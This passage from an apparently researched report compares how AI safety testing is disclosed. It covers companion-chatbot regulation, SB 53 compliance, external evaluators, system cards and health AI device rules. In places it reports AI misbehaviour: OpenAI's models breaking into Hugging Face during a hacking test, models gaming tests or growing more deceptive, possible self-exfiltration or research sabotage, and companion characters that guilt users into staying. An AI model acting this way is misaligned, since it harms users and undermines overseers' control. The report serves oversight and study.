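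The summary contradicts itself in two places. The text gives 17% as the share of Nomi's models whose outputs were not checked for self-harm, but the accompanying chart gives 83%. eSafety also lists Chai among the three firms that did not direct users to help when users mentioned self-harm, yet it reports Chai's statement that it switched such users to a model offering "resources and de-escalation". Chai may have meant something weaker than a referral. Anyone turning these findings into scores would have to ask eSafety which version is right.

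The companies' answers also showed that none of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app-store ratings or on users declaring their own age, and Chai took no action when it found someone under its minimum age. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate child sexual abuse material. Chub AI blocked explicit companions in Australia from July 2025, but Australians who searched for some of them saw a message that ended "Please use a VPN" (software that hides a user's location).

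### What changed, and what the notices cannot show

eSafety reports that all four services changed, or promised to change, after receiving its notices. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed the chat function for under-18s. Chai stopped offering free chat in Australia, Nomi promised further age checks, and Chub AI withdrew from the country.

The notices' own effect is hard to isolate. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, two weeks before the notices went out, although eSafety says it was engaging with providers about the expectations when Chub AI made that decision. Character.AI was already under pressure from lawsuits in the United States. Chai reported its change as of 8 March 2026, a day before most of Australia's new codes on age-restricted material took effect. Those codes require companion chatbots either to stop generating sexually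 explicit material or to check ages, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaches. That threat probably mattered more to Chai than an embarrassing report. Requiring a subscription isn't an age check, though it will keep out some children who can't pay.

The answers are also self-reported, and eSafety acknowledges that it did no technical testing. A company has good reason not to lie to a regulator, but it can truthfully say it has a filter even if the filter works poorly. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued in November 2026 that company policies and assurances are not enough to establish that safeguards work (reported in Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*). She wants regulators to have the powers and technical staff to examine systems themselves.

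The four firms also don't represent the industry. eSafety picked services popular with Australian children, left out Replika, and warned that other services might do better or worse. The four also varied in popularity. In a 2026 eSafety survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 5% had used Character.AI, 1% Chai, and under 1% each of the others. The firms' figures are more than a year old.

Australia may soon have a stronger legal tool. On 25 November 2026 its parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care, which requires online services, including AI services, to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Fines can reach 5% of global annual revenue, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). For a general-purpose developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, that is far more than A$49.5 million.

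### What general-purpose developers must disclose

The rules for general-purpose developers are based on the size of the model or company, whereas eSafety started from how children use a product. Most companion-app and health AI firms fall outside the general-purpose rules, and health AI companies answer instead to medical device regulators. The table compares the main general-purpose rules with those for companion chatbots.

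| Rule | Who is covered | What companies must publish | What goes only to officials | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new model | Incident reports; regular summaries of risk from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
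| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency reports | Incident reports, within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it; the safety chapter concerns the most capable models | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage risk | Full frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents | Underlying duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
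| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Procedure for responding to suicidal users | Yearly counts of crisis referrals, which the state then publishes | In force since January 2026; yearly reports begin in July 2027 |
| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | No reports | No regular reports | In force since November 2025 |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the most important of these for evaluation transparency because it requires companies to publish some information. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive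 details if they describe the nature of what they removed and keep the full text for five years, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. California's Attorney General enforces the law, and the law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The law requires a company to describe its approach in a safety framework and then follow it, but doesn't prescribe what the framework must promise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this as a way of generating evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies choose their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*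 (2026) is more critical. It concludes that SB 53 makes companies disclose their intentions, while real accountability would require verifying that they comply. The disagreement is largely about whether the checking will happen, and there has been little of it in public so far.

### Whether companies comply with SB 53

The best study of compliance concerns changes to safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments across the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and checks whether a reader would learn what had changed from the company's own account of a revision alone.

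Across eight revisions that companies at least partly explained, the explanations did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, including 30% that they did not mention at all. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies said less about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

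SB 53 does not seem to have made companies much clearer about what they change. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of the changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to settle the matter, but a plausible explanation is that a company can justify a revision in general terms, as the law asks, without listing the commitments it altered. Zhu proposes requiring that list. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for its largest one.

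Zhu's percentages depend on fine judgements. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded the documents independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, but they agreed much more on whether it had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

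Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first public accusation of a breach, and it came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The group argued that if OpenAI found its own rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Because the law holds companies to their own promises, they can lower their risk of violating it by promising less, which may partly explain the weakening that Zhu documents.

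SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. On 10 August 2026, an official from that office told state legislators that a break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law covers only a few kinds of incident, such as injury or death, or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. The break-in happened during a test of the models' hacking skills. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

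The public learned about the break-in from OpenAI and from researchers at two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI allowed to investigate. The public learned more from this voluntary disclosure than from the law, but the researchers had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well its safeguards related to the incident worked. Bauer-Kahan's doubt is also hard for an outsider to resolve, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The state will publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. When the law was new, CalMatters (2025) noted that it did not give the public full visibility.

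Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally before, or instead of, releasing them. These summaries are confidential and due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both these reports and public system cards describe what the models can do, what the company uses them for, and which safeguards and oversight it applies. OpenAI and Anthropic are both holding back models more powerful than the ones they sell, so the confidential summaries may now cover the models that worry people most.

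On 18 November 2026, California's government recommended going further than SB 53, with state-set safety standards, compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes two bills that Newsom had recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The recommendations still need legislation. If they become law, independent test results could replace some of what companies now publish about themselves.

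### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act adds little to what outsiders can read, because the state amended it to follow SB 53 closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports, which could become a useful source. The law takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has yet been able to study compliance. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules by the American think tank CSIS, finds a wider pattern in which the American bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what industry already does.

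The EU's system is more demanding but less public. Its AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models, with further duties for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. The main contrast with California, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is that the code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whereas SB 53 requires companies to publish theirs. Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on the risks of each covered model. The public gets only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

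The code's rules on revisions are better than SB 53's, at least as written. Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year, attach a log of how and why the frameworks changed, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. As Zhu notes, the AI Office therefore has the information to calculate how much each signatory leaves unexplained. It could publish the results without a new law.

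The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the AI Office issued a template for it in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found that more than six months later, no major provider had published one, even though many had released updated models. This finding concerns training data rather than safety testing, and it predates the start of the EU's enforcement powers in August 2026. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a company has disclosed something just because the law requires it.

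### Companion chatbots in the United States

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, mostly regulates how operators run their products. Operators must make clear that the user is talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user of this at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. They must also have a procedure for handling talk of suicide and publish it on their website. The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it could apply to some general-purpose products as well as to Nomi or Replika.

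From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, and the state will publish the data. Ranking firms by this number could mislead badly. An app might make many referrals because it detects distress that others miss, because its users are unusually troubled, or because it has more users. The law does not require operators to report their number of users or an error rate alongside the count, and the Australian answers suggest that many firms wouldn't have an error rate to give.

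New York's companion law took effect earlier, in November 2025, and requires less disclosure. Operators must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human, but they don't have to send the state regular reports. Outsiders can test whether the reminders appear, but the law gives them no figures for comparing firms' safety work.

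### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, made the most ambitious demand for information. In September 2025 its commissioners voted 3-0 to order seven companies to answer questions about their AI companions. TeckNexus' *FTC Probe Targets AI Chatbot Companions* lists them as Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

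The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* asks for almost everything missing from the companies' own figures. Each company had to give its total number of employees and the number, job titles and divisions of those working on trust and safety, AI ethics, or AI training, testing and monitoring. It also had to report monthly revenue and profit for each companion product, describe how it tested and red-teamed the product before release, and give the measures and thresholds it used to decide when a version was ready. The FTC also asked which protections each company had considered and rejected, and why. Answers to that question come closer than any staff count to showing what a company was willing to give up for safety. The answers had to cover the period from January 2022 onwards, and a company official had to swear to them.

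Someone with those answers could compare safety staff with revenue at OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI over several years, but outsiders are unlikely to get them. In the order, the FTC promises to report confidential commercial or financial information only in aggregate or without names, and companies will probably mark most of the interesting numbers confidential. The FTC appears to have published no results by early December 2026. Its earlier 6(b) study of social media and video-streaming companies took almost four years from orders to report.

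Character.AI received both the Australian notice and the FTC's order, and each asked about its trust and safety staff. The public knows it has 37 such staff because eSafety chose to publish the answers company by company. The FTC ordered OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI to supply the same kind of number, but none of those figures is public, and none of the four gave a headcount in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. Nomi, which has seven employees, has therefore disclosed more about its safety staffing than companies thousands of times its size, because a regulator required an answer and published it.

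## What general-purpose and companion developers publish about their own safety tests

Large general-purpose developers publish the most detailed accounts of AI safety testing in their system cards, some of which run to more than 200 pages. California law now requires summaries of some of this material, but the fullest cards go well beyond that. Companion-app firms publish almost nothing comparable, and most of what outsiders know about their testing comes from answers that Australia's regulator demanded.

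### A detailed system card

The Future of Life Institute listed what nine developers had published about their tests for its 2026 index. OpenAI's spring 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 was one of the most complete. It centres on three dangers that OpenAI's safety framework tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI rates a model "High" on one of these if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create a new one.

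Some of the biological tests measure knowledge. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 350 unpublished questions about solving problems in virology experiments and 156 about laboratory protocols that experts had written out. The protocol questions are hard enough that, among twelve people with PhDs who tried them, a score of 36.4% reached the 80th percentile. Other tests check whether the model can do design tasks, such as creating DNA sequences that particular proteins will bind to. GPT-5.5 beat the baselines on some knowledge tests but stayed under the thresholds OpenAI had set in advance for the design tasks, so OpenAI rated it High rather than Critical.

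Results like these depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do. A model that fails on one attempt may succeed with better tools, more attempts or less training to refuse. In the cyber tests, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a computer with hacking tools and ran each standard challenge 16 times. It also tested a version that refused less. GPT-5.5 did so well that scores on these challenges could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model, so OpenAI added harder tests, including open-ended attacks on widely used and well-defended software such as browsers. GPT-5.5 couldn't produce a complete working attack on such targets by itself, and OpenAI again rated it High.

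OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's research ability on 41 real bugs from its own experiments and 20 problems that had each held up senior staff for at least a day. It found modest gains over the previous model and rated GPT-5.5 below High. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, though it found no evidence of severe problems. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that result about a product it was launching.

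The card leaves out some tests that other developers have shown to be feasible. It has no test of manipulation, or whether the model can change people's beliefs in harmful ways. Google DeepMind tests for this in a study with human participants, and Anthropic has tested its models on scenarios about voter suppression and political polarisation. The card also has no human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the AI.

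A system card also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 did not have "a plausible chance" of reaching High on self-improvement. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### A thin card, and no card

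Among the large American developers in the index, xAI (now SpaceXSI) had the thinnest model card. It covers Grok 4.1 and dates from November 2025. The Future of Life Institute was still relying on it in June 2026, although Grok 4.3 was available by then. All the results the Institute took from it come from three pages.

On those pages, xAI gives scores on question sets about biology, chemistry and hacking, on a set of hacking challenges, and on tests of lying and flattery. It removed the model's safeguards before testing for dangerous abilities, which is the right method. But it named no outside testers, ran no test of AI research ability, and did not assign the model a risk level under its own safety framework. xAI also reported that Grok 4.1 had become more deceptive and manipulative. It gave no threshold, so readers can't tell whether it considered the increase acceptable or what it would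 have done about a larger one.

Even so, xAI published more than four of the other developers did. The Institute found nothing about any of these dangers in what DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published about their flagship models. Z.ai gave one hacking score, which it presented as a measure of ability, not risk. Three of these four companies are Chinese, and China has no binding national rule that requires tests for catastrophic risks of this kind, which may explain why those three published so little.

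### The terms of external evaluation

The Institute also asked companies in its survey how outsiders had tested their most capable public model before its release. Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests. The table shows the other four respondents' answers.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers named | American and British government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular and four biosecurity advisers | British government institute |
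| Deepest access to the model | No filters and no training to refuse | Filters off | No filters and no training to refuse | Blank |
| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Blank | Blank |
| Who controls publication | Varies; findings from before release need OpenAI's approval | Company writes a summary and has the final say | Blank | Testers may publish after company review; company also writes a summary |
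| Whether the company keeps testers' queries | Deletes them on request, where feasible | No | Blank | Blank |
| Outside tests before or after wide internal use | After | Blank | Before | Blank |

The survey has eight questions on this subject, including two about testers' independence and limits on their queries. OpenAI answered all eight, Google DeepMind seven, Meta four and Anthropic two. An unanswered question doesn't mean the practice was poor. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes some of what the company left out of the survey, including that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could read the model's full reasoning when testing for misalignment. But readers have to search the card for this information, and it doesn't give the length or timing of access.

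The published survey is not perfectly reliable either. On a separate question, whether the company released the same version it tested, OpenAI's column repeats Google DeepMind's answer word for word, including its references to Gemini. The Institute's grading sheet records that OpenAI released the same version, so the error seems to be in the table of answers. A researcher who copied only that table would attribute the wrong practice to OpenAI.

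OpenAI's answer on timing is the most worrying. In the same survey, it wrote that once models reach High cyber capability, using them inside the company is itself a risk, because a model that tried to copy itself out or sabotage research might succeed. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High on cyber, yet its outside testers finished only after many of its own staff had the model. External tests at that stage can still protect customers, but they come too late to prevent harm during the first weeks of internal use. Meta says its outside tests came before internal use.

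The testers are not equally independent. OpenAI says it has no financial ties to METR or to the American and British institutes. It does not say this of Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, but it says it has no governance ties to them and that no payment depends on the result. Google DeepMind also pays testers and says payment never depends on their conclusions. Paying is reasonable, since the work takes skilled people weeks. The bigger problem may be that so few organisations do this testing. Apollo Research tested for three of the four companies, and METR declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

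SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes pre-release testing from the tester's side. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received near-final versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public launch. It published its own account in December.

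SecureBio's main finding led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra. To prevent biological misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse and runs separate classifiers around it. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models tested in the same way had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on the test. Versions with full protections had refused throughout, so the public might never have noticed the problem. Without the change, though, OpenAI would have launched the model with one working layer of protection on this task instead of two.

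Some companies also pay members of the public to find weaknesses. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its forbidden biology questions, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants in both schemes sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders learn the results only if the company releases them. xAI's scheme covers ordinary software security but not the model's behaviour.

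### Why a published test may not support a safety claim

Audits have found large gaps in developers' reports. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 evaluations published after release. It covered social harms such as bias, not catastrophic risk. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas it had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously.

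Another 2025 paper, by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, proposes STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Developers following it would explain, among other things, how they elicited the model's abilities, how people scored on the same test, and how they got from the results to a conclusion. That last explanation is often the weakest part of a card, because a well-run test can still fail to establish what the company says about safety.

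A model can score low on a test of dangerous abilities because the test is weak. OpenAI describes its tests of research ability as a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least as much as they show. Meta says the same of some biological tests that it ran without giving the model outside tools. Showing that a model is safe is harder than showing that it is dangerous, which takes only one success, because the company has to argue that nobody else would get more out of the model than its testers did. That argument is harder to make when the model can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about four pages on whether the model games its tests or only pretends to share its developer's aims.

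A test also can't show that a model is below a dangerous level if the model scores close to the maximum, because a much more dangerous model would get nearly the same score. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges on Cybench, a standard hacking test, on the first attempt, and Anthropic says the latest models are close to the maximum score on tests of this type.

Companies rely on judgement when their tests are no longer informative. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. According to the Future of Life Institute, it based this partly on a measure of how fast its models were improving and partly on the view of its responsible scaling officer, who had talked to staff and watched their work. It also ran research tasks, but did not use the scores for the decision. This approach is sensible if the scores are no longer informative, but outsiders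 can't repeat a conversation with Anthropic's staff, and disagreements about such judgements are hard to settle from a system card. Mowshowitz, for example, read the card for a later model and headed his discussion of the same question "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

The tested model may also differ from the released one. Google DeepMind told the Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests. It chose the survey option that it had documented all such changes, then explained that the card for 3.1 Pro did not mention them. It reasoned that an earlier report, on Gemini 3 Pro, had covered such changes and that 3.1 was not a new flagship for this purpose. The Institute's grading sheet repeats the chosen option but omits the explanation. The changes may well have been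 harmless, but anyone who read only the sheet would think the company had disclosed them.

Anthropic sells its newest model under two names, with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cyber safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply for access (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). A test of what Mythos can do is good evidence of how dangerous Fable would be if its safeguards failed, but not of how often they fail.

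Finally, good answers to written questions may not lead to real-world harm. Uplift trials test this directly, but none of the nine developers reported one for the flagship model that the Institute examined. Anthropic had run two for the previous version of Opus. Google DeepMind could cite a trial by Panoplia Laboratories that compared novices doing laboratory work with AI to novices with internet access only, but it used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. These trials are slow, and developers now replace their models every few months, so the best evidence is usually about an older model.

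None of the nine reported hiring independent experts to check its own evaluations, either. These experts would review a developer's tests, data and conclusions, whereas external testers run their own tests, as SecureBio did on OpenAI's model. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will check whether a company followed its safety framework, so a company could pass while running weak tests that its framework allows.

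### What companion-app firms publish

No companion-app firm appears to have published anything like a system card. They describe their protections, and sometimes their principles, but rarely publish test results that an outsider could check.

Character.AI has published the most. In December 2024 it announced a separate model for teenagers with stricter limits on romantic and sexual content, and it later added a weekly activity report for parents. It announced these features without reporting how often the teenage model produced content it was supposed to avoid. In 2023 Chai published a paper, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, which sets out principles and includes some experimental results. It is the closest thing to a system card from this group, but it is more than three years old. Replika and Nomi don't seem to have published even that much about testing. Nomi says it has held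 back models that failed its checks, so it must have some results, which it could easily publish.

All these firms publish terms of use. Rauh and colleagues read those of Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. All five contained clauses implying that users alone are responsible for how the service works, including what the model says and the users' own safety. All except Replika reserved the right to change the terms immediately and without notice. Nomi and Linky stated that they could use personal data for "any purpose", which Rauh and colleagues say breaches European data protection law. Unlike a system card, these terms do not describe how the model behaves.

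### A walk through five companion apps

Because the firms publish so little, the best description of these products comes from outside them. Rauh and colleagues listed over 130 apps and, among those that focus on simulated relationships and let the user customise a character, chose the five with the most users. In November 2025, one researcher followed the same script in each app. The researcher created an account and a character, explored everything available without paying, bought in-app currency and a subscription, and then went through the steps to cancel. The script also included leaving the app for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what each app did to bring the user back.

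Two people then independently annotated recordings of the second and third rounds and compared notes. They looked mainly for "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". They found 276. The table gives the two main types, along with counts of human-like presentation (for example, a character that claims to be hungry) and of stereotypes and erotica.

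| App | Hidden or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices | Human-like presentation | Stereotypes and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 2 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 13 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 33 |

The apps use the user's relationship with the character to keep them as a customer. When the researcher said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription screens and keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and offered games of chance for in-app currency. Its opening screen also showed characters that hinted at incest. Replika,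 Linky and Paradot track the relationship with levels, so users lose their progress if they leave.

The counts don't rank the apps well. Replika has the most dark patterns of the two main types but the least erotica, so its rank depends on which measure is given more weight. Apps with more screens and features also give annotators more to find. Each entry counts once regardless of severity, whether it is a confusing price list or a character suggesting incest. The annotators disagreed on relatively few items, but they disagreed twice as often in the open-ended category, where they had to decide whether ordinary marketing had become manipulation.

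The method also leaves out most of what a system card would cover. The researcher sent only a few messages, as an adult man seeking a female companion, and did not try to make the models misbehave. The paper states that this was not a systematic test of the models. The study therefore doesn't measure how often Replika or Nomi mishandles talk of suicide, and it can't show what happens after months of use, when dependence would be most likely. It is strong evidence about design, because the companies chose the buttons, levels and notifications, and these don't vary between conversations as a model's replies do.

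### Companion risks in general-purpose system cards

OpenAI has published some of the most useful tests for companion-type harm. In October 2025, after lawsuits over suicides, it reported results for a new version of GPT-5. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. In conversations designed to test for unhealthy emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental-health experts, and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

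OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so the figures don't show how often its models fail in ordinary use. It also decided what counted as a good answer and used automated graders to score the replies. Still, this is more than the companion-app firms publish, and OpenAI was frank in reporting the old version's 50% for a product that hundreds of millions of people were using.

OpenAI has since made the tests more realistic. The GPT-6 Astra card reports tests in which simulated users put pressure on the model over a whole conversation, which is closer to how people use a companion than asking a single question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also lists MentalHealthBench and tests of replies to users under 18. These subjects still get little space. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the section on simulated mental-health conversations takes up less than a page, compared with about 28 pages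 for tests of whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. Page counts are a crude measure, but the difference fits a document that OpenAI writes mainly for readers who worry about catastrophe.

Anthropic also disclosed, in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, that the model gave worse responses than before about suicide and self-harm, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. Anthropic said it had largely dealt with these problems on its own site, claude.ai, by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives there), and that it was working on a training fix for later models. A companion-app firm that rented Fable 5 would write its own system prompt, so the weaknesses would remain unless the firm read the card and wrote its own fix.

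## Clinical studies and device records of health AI companies

Health AI companies don't usually publish system cards. The public evidence about their products comes from clinical trials, companies' studies of their own software, scores on medical benchmarks, and the summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) releases when it lets a company sell a medical device. American law treats software as a medical device only if it has certain uses, and a company can often design or describe a product to fall outside that definition. The common assumption that health AI companies are the most careful AI developers because regulators supervise them is therefore right for only some products.

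### What each kind of evidence can show

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients or clinicians by chance to use the software or go without it, then compare the results. A trial is the best evidence on whether a product helps patients, but most trials are too small to detect rare harms. If none of 300 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be about 1%. (A standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of patients.)

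In a validation study, a company has clinicians check its software's output. Such a study can cover far more cases than a trial, so it is more likely to catch rare errors. But the company chooses the cases and decides what counts as an error, and the study often involves no real patients.

Benchmarks cost even less to run. MedQA, for example, consists of questions from medical licensing exams, so anyone can run it on any model and compare the scores. But patients don't describe their problems the way exam questions do. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models in Healthcare* describes a review of 519 studies that tested language models for health uses, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

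An FDA summary is the only evidence here that shows a regulator reviewed the product before it went on sale. But the company usually writes the summary and can leave out a lot.

### When software counts as a medical device

Software is generally a medical device in the United States if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Makers can avoid that status in two main ways.

One exclusion, from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, covers software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and the software doesn't analyse medical images or similar signals. Viz.ai's stroke software doesn't qualify because it reads brain scans, and neither does software that advises patients directly. An answer engine that cites its sources might qualify.

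The other covers low-risk "wellness" products. An app can offer help with everyday stress without FDA review, but it becomes a device if its maker claims that it treats depression. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that references to a disease, or functions that suggest clinical decision-making, can bring even a low-risk product under the FDA's oversight.

The FDA loosened its policies on clinician software and wellness products in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), it will ease enforcement for some clinician software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, and for wellness products that measure things like blood pressure. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.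 Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not seek public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, however, argues that the new documents add some flexibility but do not rewrite the old policy.

One part of the new guidance could improve transparency. The FDA now expects makers of clinician software that isn't classified as a medical device to provide clear, accessible documentation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). But guidance isn't binding, and these companies don't have to file anything with the FDA that the public can read.

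A separate transparency rule is about to end. Since January 2025, certified electronic health record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. This amounts to a compulsory model card that goes to hospitals but not to the public.

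On 26 October 2026, the federal office for health information technology (ONC) finalised a rule called HTI-5 that drops these model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also removes 14 certification criteria and should save $1.55 billion. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as much narrower than ONC's original proposal of December 2025. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, on 27 December (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. A large hospital system may succeed, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

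### What the public record of cleared devices contains

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The company doesn't necessarily have to run a new clinical study, so if the older device had little clinical evidence behind it, the new one can reach the market with little as well.

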